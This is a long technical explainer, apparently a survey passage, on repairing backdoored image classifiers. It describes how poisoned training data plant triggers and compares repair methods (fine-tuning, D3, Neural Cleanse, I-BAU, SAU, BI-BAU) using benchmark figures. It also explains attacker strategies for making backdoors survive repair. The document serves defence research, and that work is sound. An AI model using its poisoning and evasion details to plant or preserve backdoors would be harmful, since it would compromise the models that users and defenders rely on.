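# Removing backdoors from trained neural networks by adversarial training, distillation and class-distance enlargement, and the labelled clean data this needs

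## What a backdoor is, and why ordinary fine-tuning often leaves it in place

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern or phrase that the attacker has chosen. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. The first backdoor attack on image classifiers, BadNets, dates from 2017. The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier that recognises stop signs correctly unless they carry the attacker's mark.

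Whoever discovers or suspects a backdoor can throw the model away or try to repair it. Repair is appealing because a good model takes money, data and computing time to train, but removing a backdoor is hard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, calls removing a known backdoor without damaging normal performance an unsolved scientific problem. The programme's researchers found ways to reduce the threat, but none that let a defender be certain the model was clean.

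### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. Suppose an attacker tampers with its 50,000 training images before training starts. He paints a 3×3 checkerboard of grey and white pixels in the bottom right corner of 5,000 of them and relabels those images "aeroplane". The victim then trains a network in the usual way. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used this set-up for one of its test attacks. The trained network classified 85.65% of ordinary test images correctly, but it classified every image with the checkerboard as an aeroplane.

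Training proceeds as usual, adjusting the network's weights to lower the average error over all 50,000 images. The altered images show cats, trucks, frogs and everything else, so only the checkerboard reliably predicts their label, "aeroplane". The network can easily learn to detect this nine-pixel pattern, and because clean images lack it, learning it barely affects how the network classifies them.

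An attacker poisons training data by replacing an image x with φ(x, t), where t is the trigger and φ is the rule for applying it. This notation follows *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 backdoor defences. If the attacker alters M of the N training examples, the poison ratio is M/N, which is 10% here. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. Attackers can also edit a trained model's weights directly or hide the backdoor in its architecture, but poisoning the data is the most common method in the literature.

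The checkerboard is the simplest case. Several other kinds of attack matter for judging a repair:

- A patch attack stamps a fixed pattern on one spot, as in the running example. The "Trojan" attack is a variant in which the attacker computes the patch from the network's own weights.
- A blended attack lays a faint pattern over the whole picture. Li and colleagues mixed in random noise at 20% strength.
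- In a clean-label attack every label stays correct. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, for example by adding noise that obscures the object, so that the network comes to rely on the trigger. The SIG attack does something similar with faint waves of brightness.
- An input-dependent attack changes each picture differently. WaNet, for instance, warps the image slightly, so no fixed set of pixels constitutes the trigger.
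- An all-to-all attack has no single target class. The trigger shifts each class to the next: aeroplanes become cars, cars become birds, and the last class wraps round to the first.
- An attacker can also plant several triggers at once, each with its own pattern and possibly its own target, so a repair that removes one may leave the others working.

### What the defender holds, and how to measure success

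In nearly all of this work, the defender starts after the model has been trained. He can inspect and change its weights, but he does not know the trigger or the target class, and often does not know whether there is a backdoor. He no longer has the poisoned training data, or never had them. Reese and colleagues describe this as the everyday situation of organisations that take models from vendors or public repositories, and nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed apply after training.

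The defender has a small labelled clean set, usually 5% of the size of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 means 2,500 images. (This is a strong assumption, as the section "How many labelled clean examples the methods need" explains.) The set is too small to train a new network from scratch, a condition that *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) states explicitly. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a new network of the same design trained on the 5% alone reached 61.21% accuracy, about 24 points below the backdoored one, so the defender needs to keep what the backdoored model has learned.

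Two numbers measure the result of a repair. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images, taken from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target class. Both are necessary because a network that labels every image "frog" has an ASR of zero in the running example but classifies only frogs correctly.

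With ten classes, an ASR near 10% is roughly chance: a model that guessed at random would call a tenth of the triggered images aeroplanes. Some caution is in order, though, because a working classifier does not guess at random. If it errs on 15% of images and spreads the errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, fewer than 2% land in any one of them. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, report that models with no exposure to a blended trigger scored 2–3% on it, whereas models whose training data included just ten blended images scored 11–16%. So 10% is a fair line between an attack that works and one that mostly fails, but it does not certify that nothing is left. Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as cleared only at 5% or below. (If an evaluation leaves the target class's own images in the count, even a flawless model scores 10%, since a tenth of the images really are aeroplanes.)

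### The baseline: fine-tuning and fine-pruning

The obvious first attempt is to fine-tune the network on the 2,500 clean images with their correct labels. The defender hopes that the link between the checkerboard and the aeroplane class will weaken when training no longer reinforces it. Fine-tuning doesn't require the defender to guess what the trigger is, and it takes a few minutes on a network of this size.

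Fine-pruning, which dates from 2018, adds a pruning step before fine-tuning. The defender runs the clean images through the network, records how strongly each unit in the last convolutional layer responds, and removes the units that respond least. The method assumes that units serving the backdoor often fire independently of those serving ordinary images, so units that barely respond to clean images may serve the backdoor.

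Li and colleagues tested both against six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one, Refool, on a set of German traffic signs. Refool's trigger is a faint reflection, like one from a window pane. They gave every method 5% of the clean training data.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 17.18% | 99.73% |
| Trojan (patch) | 100% | 71.76% | 41.00% |
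| Blended | 99.97% | 36.60% | 93.62% |
| Clean-label, with patch | 99.21% | 75.08% | 29.88% |
| SIG (clean-label, waves) | 99.91% | 9.18% | 74.26% |
| Refool (reflection) | 95.16% | 14.38% | 63.49% |
| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.61% with fine-tuning and to 80.50% with fine-pruning. Any more elaborate method has to improve on these figures.

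The results vary widely around the averages, depending on the attack. Fine-tuning nearly eliminates the SIG backdoor but leaves the clean-label attack with three quarters of its success rate. Fine-pruning works best against the attack on which fine-tuning works worst, and has no effect on the plain checkerboard trigger. Li and colleagues suspect that their network was too narrow for pruning. Its last convolutional layer has few units, so the same units probably serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, and pruning cannot remove one without damaging the other. That is a guess about one small architecture, and fine-pruning might work better on a wider network.

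Data augmentation may also have helped fine-tuning by chance. Programmers routinely shift, flip and partly mask training images to add variety, and Li and colleagues did this during fine-tuning too. They suggest that the black edges left by shifting resemble the checkerboard closely enough to help the network unlearn it. Two of their side experiments fit this suggestion. When they moved a full-contrast square from the corner to the centre of the image, fine-tuning left an ASR of 90.77%. When they used small random masks as the only augmentation, the ASR for SIG stayed at 99.95%, against 9.18% with the full set of augmentations. Whether fine-tuning appears to work can therefore depend on details unrelated to the backdoor itself.

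In the newest check of the baseline, Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public framework that runs many attacks and defences under common settings, and repeated each attack with several random seeds. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a distillation method each removed BadNets in 11 of 11 runs. Against four other attacks (blended noise, reflections and two that alter the image's frequency content), the three methods together succeeded once in 69 attempts. In a second set-up of their own, with a slightly different network and half as much poisoned data, fine-tuning removed BadNets in 1 of 8 runs. They also changed one line of BackdoorBench's training recipe so that the learning rate (the size of each training step) no longer shrank towards the end of the victim model's training. The three methods then removed BadNets in 15 runs, down from all 33 under the original recipe.

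A defender who receives a model from a stranger knows none of these settings. He can also learn little from a good result on BadNets, although it is one of the attacks researchers test most often. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler digit set MNIST.

Fine-tuning has not become more dependable with larger models. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), clean fine-tuning left the ASR above 83% for five of six attacks on LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. On Qwen3-VL, another such model, it cut the ASR of a blended attack to 0.20%, but it also broke the model, whose score on ordinary questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

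### Why clean examples do so little

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if doing so would lower the error on the clean images, and the network already classifies most of those correctly. The units that respond to the checkerboard are also nearly inactive on images without one, and a unit that is inactive on the whole batch receives little or no correction. No example in the clean set shows a cat with a checkerboard and the label "cat", so the backdoor can remain unchanged while the rest of the network improves. The next three sections cover three families of methods that add a training signal against the backdoor, which clean examples alone do not provide.

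*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) examines this failure in terms of the model's weights. It separates two kinds of loss, the quantity that training minimises. The clean loss is low when the model labels ordinary images correctly, and the backdoor loss is low when the model assigns triggered images to the target class. A defender wants a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss, so ideally they would minimise the clean loss minus the backdoor loss. But the defender has no triggered images, and fine-tuning minimises only the clean loss.

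To see where that leads, they took a backdoored network with weights θ₀, fine-tuned it to weights θ₁, and measured both losses along the straight line through the two points:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀), for t from 0 to 2.

At t = 0 the network is as the defender received it, at t = 1 it has been fine-tuned, and at t = 2 its weights have moved twice as far in the same direction. The experiment covered four attacks (BadNets, WaNet and two others with input-dependent triggers) and used all the available clean data for fine-tuning, to rule out a shortage of data as the explanation. Between t = 0 and t = 1 the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Fine-tuning had settled in a region where both losses are low, so the network was slightly better on clean data but still had the backdoor. Past t = 1 the backdoor loss climbed and the attack success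 rate dropped sharply, with little increase in clean loss, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the weights in the right direction but not far enough.

Wei and colleagues offer a short piece of calculus for this. Assume that the attacker's training left θ₀ at a local minimum of the backdoor loss L. The slope of L there is zero, so a small move changes L only through its curvature:

L(θ(t)) − L(θ₀) ≈ ½ t² dᵀHd,

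where d = θ₁ − θ₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ₀. At a minimum dᵀHd cannot be negative. The backdoor loss thus grows with the square of the distance, and going twice as far gives four times the increase. This accounts well for why small moves accomplish so little. As a promise that bigger moves will succeed it is weaker. The approximation holds only near θ₀, and a minimum can be almost flat in some directions, in which case dᵀHd is close to zero and the defender can travel a long way without disturbing the backdoor.

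### Fine-tuning that moves further

The remedy that Wei and colleagues draw from this, Distance-Driven Detoxification or D3, is still fine-tuning on clean data, with a different objective. It pushes the weights as far as possible from where they started, subject to a limit on the clean loss. In practice D3 minimises

−(distance from the starting weights) + λ · max(0, clean loss − ε).

The second term is zero while the clean loss stays below the tolerance ε and grows once the loss exceeds it. The multiplier λ sets how much that excess counts. The method measures distance only on the network's linear layers, because with 2,500 images a network free to change every weight would soon overfit. It also holds the overall size of those weights fixed, since multiplying them all by ten would produce a large distance without changing any classification.

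The comparison of D3 with the baselines used seven attacks from BackdoorBench, on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data. The average attack success rate was 96.91% before any repair. Fine-tuning reduced it to 38.86% and fine-pruning to 52.31%. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation, reduced it to 3.91%. This method computes each step from the point near the current weights where the loss is highest, which steers training towards broad, flat regions of the loss. D3 reduced the rate to 0.46%, with a clean accuracy of 91.93%, compared with 92.09% for plain fine-tuning.

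The average attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning is close to the 37.36% of 2021, but only by coincidence, and the results for individual attacks differ widely. Blended noise kept an ASR of 96.11% here, compared with 36.60% in 2021, while BadNets fell to 1.48%, compared with 17.18%.

These figures suggest that much of the weakness of fine-tuning comes from how people do it, and a defender with clean data has little reason to stop at the plain version. D3, however, has a setting, λ, that a defender can get wrong without noticing. With λ at 10, the blended attack ended with an ASR of 0.22% and a clean accuracy of 92.29%. With λ at 40, the accuracy rose to 92.78%, but the ASR rose to 23.36%. In practice, a defender can measure the accuracy but not the ASR, because he does not have the trigger, so if he tunes λ for accuracy he will choose the setting that removes the backdoor less effectively.

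The attacker can also prepare for fine-tuning. If a backdoor survives because the weights sit in a flat region, he can train the model to make that region even flatter. Wei and colleagues tested this by training backdoored models with sharpness-aware minimisation at three strengths. Plain fine-tuning then left BadNets, previously the easy case, at 26.30%, 33.01% and 71.24%. FT-SAM lost most of its advantage, and left the strongest version of the blended attack at 91.93%. D3 stayed below 3% in every test, but the attacker could prepare in other ways. D3 moves only the linear layers away from their starting point, so an attacker who knew that could try to put the backdoor in the other layers.

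## Adversarial training against reconstructed triggers

The defender doesn't know the trigger, but he has a network that reacts to it, so he can search for changes to the input that cause a reaction. The methods in this section run this search and then use adversarial training, which means training the network on clean images altered in this way, with their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the changes.

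### Neural Cleanse: one search per class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a two-step repair based on the distance between classes. It should be hard to make a clean network label every cat, truck and frog as "aeroplane" by adding one fixed pattern, because the pattern has to outweigh everything else in the picture. In the backdoored network of the running example, nine pixels are enough. The smallest pattern that sends all other classes to "aeroplane" therefore can't be larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the pattern needed for a class the attacker did not target.

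The defender looks for these patterns by optimisation, a procedure known as trigger inversion. A pattern consists of a picture Δ, which holds its colours, and a mask m, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far Δ replaces the original there. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For a candidate class t, the defender searches for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

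over the clean images, where f is the network. The loss is low when the network assigns the altered images to t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask, which roughly counts the replaced pixels, and λ sets how much size matters. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern kept working on more than 99% of the images. With ten classes, the defender runs ten searches and gets ten patterns.

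He then checks whether one of them is abnormally small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pattern for "aeroplane" has size 9 and the other nine have sizes 62, 66, 70 and so on up to 94. The median is 76. The median distance from that median is 10, and multiplying it by a standard correction factor of 1.4826 gives 14.8. The aeroplane pattern lies 67 below the median, so its anomaly index is 67/14.8, or about 4.5. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its pattern is small and its index is above 2. In tests on six backdoored networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, the index exceeded 3 every time, while for clean versions of the same networks it stayed below 2.

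To remove the backdoor, the defender stamps the recovered pattern on some of his clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the network on them. The stamp activates the units that clean images leave inactive, so training can correct those units.

The recovered pattern rarely matches the attacker's trigger exactly. In the traffic-sign network, the planted trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search returned a pattern of size 14.71 in the same corner. For a face recogniser with a Trojan trigger of 3,481 pixels, it returned a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the picture. To check whether the recovered pattern and the real trigger activate the same units, Wang and colleagues measured the 1% of units in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, the average response was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered pattern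 and 304 with the real trigger. In the face recogniser, the corresponding averages were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1. The recovered pattern there activated the same units only about half as strongly as the real trigger, so retraining against it may leave part of the real trigger's effect in place.

### When the search finds the wrong pattern, or none

In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. It cut the ASR of BadNets from 95.03% to 1.27% and brought four others below 8%. For the blended and SIG attacks, clean accuracy and ASR did not change to two decimals, presumably because the search flagged no class and the model was never retrained. Both triggers cover the whole image, so they wouldn't necessarily count as small when size is measured by the number of replaced pixels. Results for the same type of attack can differ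 between studies, though. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of a blended attack to 0.00% but left SIG at 99.57%.

The outlier test also assumes that most classes are clean. Suppose the attacker in the invented example had targeted seven classes, with pattern sizes from 9 to 15, and left three alone, with sizes 70, 80 and 90. The median would be 13.5, close to the sizes for all seven targeted classes, and the only outliers would be the three clean classes. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with seven triggers for seven classes, and it detected none of them. Against an all-to-all attack, where every class is a target, Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR only from 85.02% to 82.88%.

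Natural triggers cause a different problem. Even in a network that nobody has poisoned, some classes may be easy to reach with a small pattern. If that pattern is smaller than the planted trigger, a defender who goes by size retrains against the wrong one. In a face recogniser for 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged the real target class along with 23 classes that nobody had attacked. Wang and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless, because the defender can retrain against every flagged pattern. That is true as long as the planted trigger is among them. If many clean classes have small patterns, or if the attacker chooses a large trigger, the planted one may not stand out at all. (A trigger that flips only one class into one other can also escape, since the search looks for patterns that work on images of every class. The section "Enlarging the distances between classes" takes up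 such pairs.)

The search time is proportional to the number of classes. For the face recogniser, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most of the searches early.

### One perturbation shared by all images

Zeng and colleagues gave up the class-by-class search. They look for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the most damaging single change to the inputs:

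min over θ of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ].

The pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the n clean images and their labels, L is the loss, δ is one pattern added to every image, and C limits the size of δ. The inner maximisation finds the pattern that raises the average loss most, and the outer minimisation changes the weights to reduce that loss. The defender needn't know the target class, because the search raises the loss on the correct labels without aiming for any particular wrong one. The defender also needn't assume that most classes are clean. Neural Cleanse is roughly a special case of this minimax problem, in which the defender solves the inner part once and then the outer part.

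Ordinary adversarial training has a similar formula, with the maximum inside the sum:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ C of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ].

Here each image has its own δᵢ, because the aim is to protect a network from people who tailor a change to one particular input. This is much harder than protecting it from a single shared δ. Even unpoisoned networks are vulnerable to tailored changes, and training against all of them lowers accuracy, as the section "What removal costs in clean accuracy" shows. A shared δ is closer to what a backdoor attacker planted, because a patch trigger works on cats, trucks and frogs alike.

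A shared pattern also leaves less to learn from the clean set. For CIFAR-10, δ consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), whereas ordinary adversarial training has 3,072 for each image. Zeng and colleagues proved a bound on how often a linear classifier that resists triggers on the clean set will fail on new images. In the corresponding bound for changes tailored to each image, one term is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input values (√d is about 55 for CIFAR-10). Deep networks aren't linear, and the bound that Zeng and colleagues give for them is less favourable, so this is a reason to expect the method to work with few images, but not a guarantee.

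The obvious way to solve the minimax problem is to alternate between computing a universal perturbation and taking a training step on images that carry it. Zeng and colleagues ran this procedure 20 times on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, using an off-the-shelf algorithm to compute the perturbations. The ASR fell slowly and erratically within a run and differed widely between runs.

They blame both the off-the-shelf algorithm and the training step. The algorithm computes a perturbation for each image and adds these together, so they may cancel out. In the training step, if δ were the exact maximum, Danskin's theorem would let the defender treat it as a constant when computing the gradient for the weights. A real search stops short of the maximum, so the gradient is off by an unknown amount.

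### I-BAU: correcting for an imperfect search

Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, or I-BAU, is the algorithm that Zeng and colleagues propose instead. Write H(δ, θ) for the average loss in the minimax problem. The pattern that the search returns depends on the weights, so changing θ affects H directly and also through δ:

full gradient = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ.

The alternating method uses only the direct gradient, ∂H/∂θ. The remaining term, the correction, contains the response Jacobian dδ/dθ, a matrix of how each entry of the pattern changes with each weight. At an exact maximum, ∂H/∂δ is zero and the correction vanishes, so the alternating method would be sound if the search were perfect.

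Computing the response Jacobian by brute force would mean repeating the search for every weight. The defender can avoid this because ∂H/∂δ is zero at the maximum and has to stay zero as θ changes. Differentiating that condition with respect to θ gives

dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ.

I-BAU applies this formula at the imperfect δ, as an approximation. One round goes as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0 and take several gradient steps that raise H, keeping ‖δ‖ within C.
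2. Approximate the effect of the response Jacobian at that δ with a few passes of an iterative solver (Zeng and colleagues used five), without ever storing the full matrices.
3. Add the correction to the direct gradient.
4. Move the weights a step against the sum, then begin the next round with a new δ.

A toy case shows what the correction does. Let H = θδ − δ²/2, where θ and δ are scalars and θ = 1. The maximum over δ is θ²/2, reached at δ = θ, so the true gradient with respect to θ is θ = 1. Suppose the search stops early, at δ = 0.5. The direct gradient ∂H/∂θ equals δ, so it is only 0.5. The remaining slope in δ is ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 0.5. The second derivative in δ is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the response is −(−1)⁻¹ · 1 = 1, which means that the best δ rises by the same amount as θ. The correction is the response times the remaining slope, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and adding it to the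 direct gradient gives the true gradient, 1.

The toy calculation is exact because H is quadratic in δ, so its curvature is constant. A neural network's curvature varies, so the correction is only approximate. The formula also assumes that the best pattern lies inside the size limit. If the search reaches the limit, the slope there may not be zero and the derivation no longer applies. Zeng and colleagues prove that their approximate gradient approaches the true one as the inner search gets longer, but only under convexity assumptions that deep networks don't satisfy. The evidence for I-BAU is therefore mainly experimental. In the same BadNets setting where plain alternation was erratic, I-BAU could suppress the backdoor in a single round, and the ASR fell more smoothly within each run.

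### How well I-BAU works

For the main tests, Zeng and colleagues used a simplified VGG, a small network with three blocks of two convolutional layers each. They poisoned 20% of the training data and gave the defender 5,000 clean images, twice the usual number for CIFAR-10. They set C, the limit on the trigger's size, to 10. Size here is the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A 3×3 patch changes 27 values by at most 1 each, so its size is at most √27, or about 5.2, which is well within the limit.

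Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent on CIFAR-10. The two "faint" triggers are patterns optimised to be hard to see, by limiting either the number of altered pixels or the overall strength. The smooth trigger is designed to be inconspicuous in the image's frequency content.

| Attack | Before repair | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 84.94 / 98.28 | 83.42 / 8.76 | 83.35 / 12.30 |
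| Blended | 84.82 / 99.78 | 83.08 / 33.96 | 82.30 / 12.96 |
| Faint, few pixels | 85.36 / 100 | 83.02 / 8.78 | 84.08 / 9.54 |
| Faint, low strength | 85.26 / 100 | 80.68 / 8.08 | 83.48 / 7.48 |
| Smooth | 85.34 / 99.24 | 83.72 / 46.88 | 83.46 / 18.30 |
| Trojan, square | 84.76 / 99.66 | 81.30 / 8.02 | 83.18 / 9.82 |
| Trojan, watermark | 84.92 / 99.96 | 81.76 / 6.02 | 83.58 / 3.42 |
| All-to-all patch | 86.38 / 85.02 | 85.38 / 82.88 | 80.34 / 10.46 |

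Where Neural Cleanse finds the trigger, the two methods perform about equally well. I-BAU's advantage is that it never fails outright in this table. It did worst on the smooth trigger, where an ASR of 18.30% remained and plain fine-pruning did better with 9.44%, and on the all-to-all attack, where accuracy fell by six points. By the stricter 5% threshold of Xu and colleagues, only the watermark backdoor counts as removed.

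The CIFAR-10 figures also come from a favourable stopping point. More rounds lower both the ASR and the accuracy, and Zeng and colleagues took their result from the round where accuracy had dropped to that of the best competing method. This makes the comparison fair, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't use the same rule, because they don't know which competing method is best.

The results were better on German traffic signs. After 100 rounds, the ASR was at most 5.11% for all eight attacks and 0.04% for the all-to-all attack. Clean accuracy rose in every case (from 97.69% to 99.38% for BadNets) because the network had 5,000 new images to learn from.

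The hardest test combined seven triggers, each with its own target class. On the traffic signs, I-BAU lowered the average ASR from 99.37% to 4.18% and kept accuracy at 99.09%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, but it needed more than 200 rounds, and accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. The patch and blended triggers each still had an ASR above 18%. A distillation method of the kind described in the next section did about as well on CIFAR-10, with an average ASR of 10.93% at the same accuracy.

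I-BAU is fast because it doesn't search class by class. Against single triggers, it took 6.82 seconds on average to bring the ASR on CIFAR-10 below 20%, while Neural Cleanse took 385. On the traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes, they took 7.84 and 1,865 seconds. I-BAU also kept working with far fewer clean images, which the section "How many labelled clean examples the methods need" covers.

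Zeng and colleagues also tested I-BAU on triggers that are not a fixed pattern added to the image. It reduced WaNet, which warps the image, from 99.62% to 10.80%, and an input-dependent attack from 99.20% to 9.58%, while accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. For WaNet, they removed the size limit and used a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of the 0.1 in their main tests. They report that the same experiments needed more rounds on other graphics card models.

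I-BAU did worse when other groups ran it. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Wei and colleagues, with a larger network and 2,500 clean images, it cut the success rate of BadNets to 1.21% but left an input-dependent attack at 63.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it left even BadNets at 98.31%. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports 46.40% for a blended attack and 93.62% for SIG. Both groups were presenting rival methods and had little reason to tune I-BAU for each attack, whereas Zeng and colleagues had tuned it for WaNet. Defenders who don't know the attack can't tune for it either, so the later figures are probably closer to what they should expect.

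### Training only against errors that both networks share

A single additive pattern poorly describes a trigger that changes each image differently. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) instead uses a separate perturbation for each image, as in ordinary adversarial training, but selects which perturbations to train against.

The selection compares the network under repair with a frozen copy of the backdoored original. Suppose the trigger makes the original classify a picture of a cat as an aeroplane. If the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired network makes the same mistake. An image with a surviving trigger is therefore a *shared adversarial example*, an altered image that both networks assign to the same wrong class. If a perturbation causes an error only in the network under repair, or leads the two networks to different wrong classes, it can't be a surviving trigger, and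 training against it lowers accuracy without helping to remove the backdoor.

SAU alternates between a search and a training step. For each clean image, the search takes five gradient steps towards a perturbation that raises the loss of both networks and makes their outputs agree. The training step lowers the usual loss on clean images and adds a penalty on the altered ones,

−log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the network under repair gives to the original's wrong answer. The penalty is about 2.3 at p = 0.9 and about 0.1 at p = 0.1. It applies only where the original was wrong, and it asks only that the repaired network stop agreeing, not that it name the correct class.

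With 5% clean data on CIFAR-10, SAU lowered the attack success rate to 1.53% for BadNets, 1.27% for an input-dependent attack, 1.67% for SIG and 6.14% for the blended attack. Clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points for BadNets and 2.5 for the blended attack, and rose for the other two.

A third measure that Wei and colleagues report, the share of triggered images that the repaired network classifies correctly, reflects the looser goal. For SIG it was 57.96%, compared with a clean accuracy of 88.56%. For the blended attack on Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell to 0.06%, but the network classified 25.27% of the triggered images correctly, about half its rate on clean ones. Some of that loss may come from the pattern obscuring the picture. But an attacker who wants any misclassification, rather than a particular wrong class, could still use such a trigger.

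In theory, SAU guarantees that limiting shared errors also limits the backdoor if the trigger lies within the range of the search. In the experiments, the search could change each colour value by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The largest change that WaNet's warping makes to a pixel averages 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU removed the backdoor, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, where it failed. Wei and colleagues describe this as a weakness of adversarial training in general, including I-BAU. The limit isn't absolute, since SAU also removed BadNets, whose white patch changes pixels on a dark background by far more than 0.2. A defender can widen the range, but this also allows perturbations that change what the picture shows.

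### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

A low ASR after repair may also be temporary. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (June 2026) tests repaired networks with a retuning attack, in which an adversary fine-tunes the network for a few epochs on data that include a small number of poisoned examples. According to the paper, a network that never had the backdoor resists this attack. SAU had lowered the ASR of BadNets to 3.00%, but retuning raised it to 96.90%. The researchers conclude that earlier methods correct the network's outputs but leave much of the backdoor in its weights.

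The paper's explanation uses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but here the aim is to cause it for the backdoor alone. The paper treats the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning as three tasks learned in sequence. This order is a simplification, since the network learned the first two from the same data. A repair is complete if, on both clean and triggered images, the final network gives the same outputs as a network trained only on the clean task.

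Earlier work had found that learning a new task disturbs an old one more when the two are similar. The unlearning task should therefore be as similar as possible to the backdoor task, but with corrected labels, and overlap as little as possible with the clean task. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, θ_c the weights after learning the clean task, and θ_b the weights after learning the backdoor. The gradients of the unlearning task should be parallel to θ_b − θ_c, the direction in which the backdoor moved the network, and perpendicular to θ_c − θ₀. This derivation approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which works best for very wide networks.

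The condition means that the backdoored network should assign an altered image to the target class, while a clean network should still recognise it correctly. Ordinary adversarial perturbations may not meet the second requirement. The defender has no clean network, so can't test for it.

The proposed method, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), uses the network under repair in place of the missing clean one, and this substitute improves during training. The method alternates between searching for altered images and training on them. The search finds images that the original network mislabels but the current one still labels correctly. It also favours changes that shift the network's internal features in the direction of the backdoor, which it estimates from the difference between the last-layer weights of the two networks. The training step then trains the current network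 on these images with their correct labels. One extra term keeps the weights that matter for clean images near their old values, and another pushes the weights that matter for the altered images away from theirs. D3, in the last section, also pushes weights away from their starting point, but has no altered images to indicate which ones matter.

The averages below cover ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network and 5% clean data. In the query attack, a weaker form of reactivation, the adversary can only send inputs and observe the outputs. The last row shows an idealised defender who can train on real triggered images. The BI-BAU figures are for the version that doesn't know the target class.

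| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retuning | ASR after query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | – | – |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| Real triggers known | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |

After retuning, BI-BAU's ASR is close to the idealised defender's, and its accuracy is about the same as SAU's. In a test of its components on four of the attacks, plain adversarial training reduced ASR to 5.32%, but retuning raised it again to 65.67%. Adding only the terms that target the backdoor reduced the ASR after retuning to 6.82%, with accuracy at 80.82%. Also adding the terms that protect the clean task recovered about three points of accuracy and left the ASR after retuning at 5.50%. With the protective terms alone, the ASR after retuning was 74.62%, higher than with plain adversarial training.

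BI-BAU did worse in some cases than its averages suggest. Retuning brought SIG's success rate back to 33.77% after BI-BAU. On a vision transformer, a different and larger type of network, retuning raised BadNets from 3.30% to 54.98%, and the repair lowered accuracy by eight points on average. The retuning test is also an imperfect measure of how much of a backdoor remains. For Refool, the reflection attack, retuning brought the success rate back to 70.80% even in the idealised defender's network, compared with 11.60% after BI-BAU.

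The method depends on an unlearning task that runs parallel to the backdoor task and at right angles to the clean task, so an attacker can resist it by making the two tasks use the same features. The researchers built two such attacks by training the network to represent triggered images much like genuine members of the target class. BI-BAU still lowered the ASR to 5.95% on average, and retuning raised it only to 7.70%. But clean accuracy fell from 92.36% to 74.75%.

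## Distillation from a cleaner teacher or into a clean student

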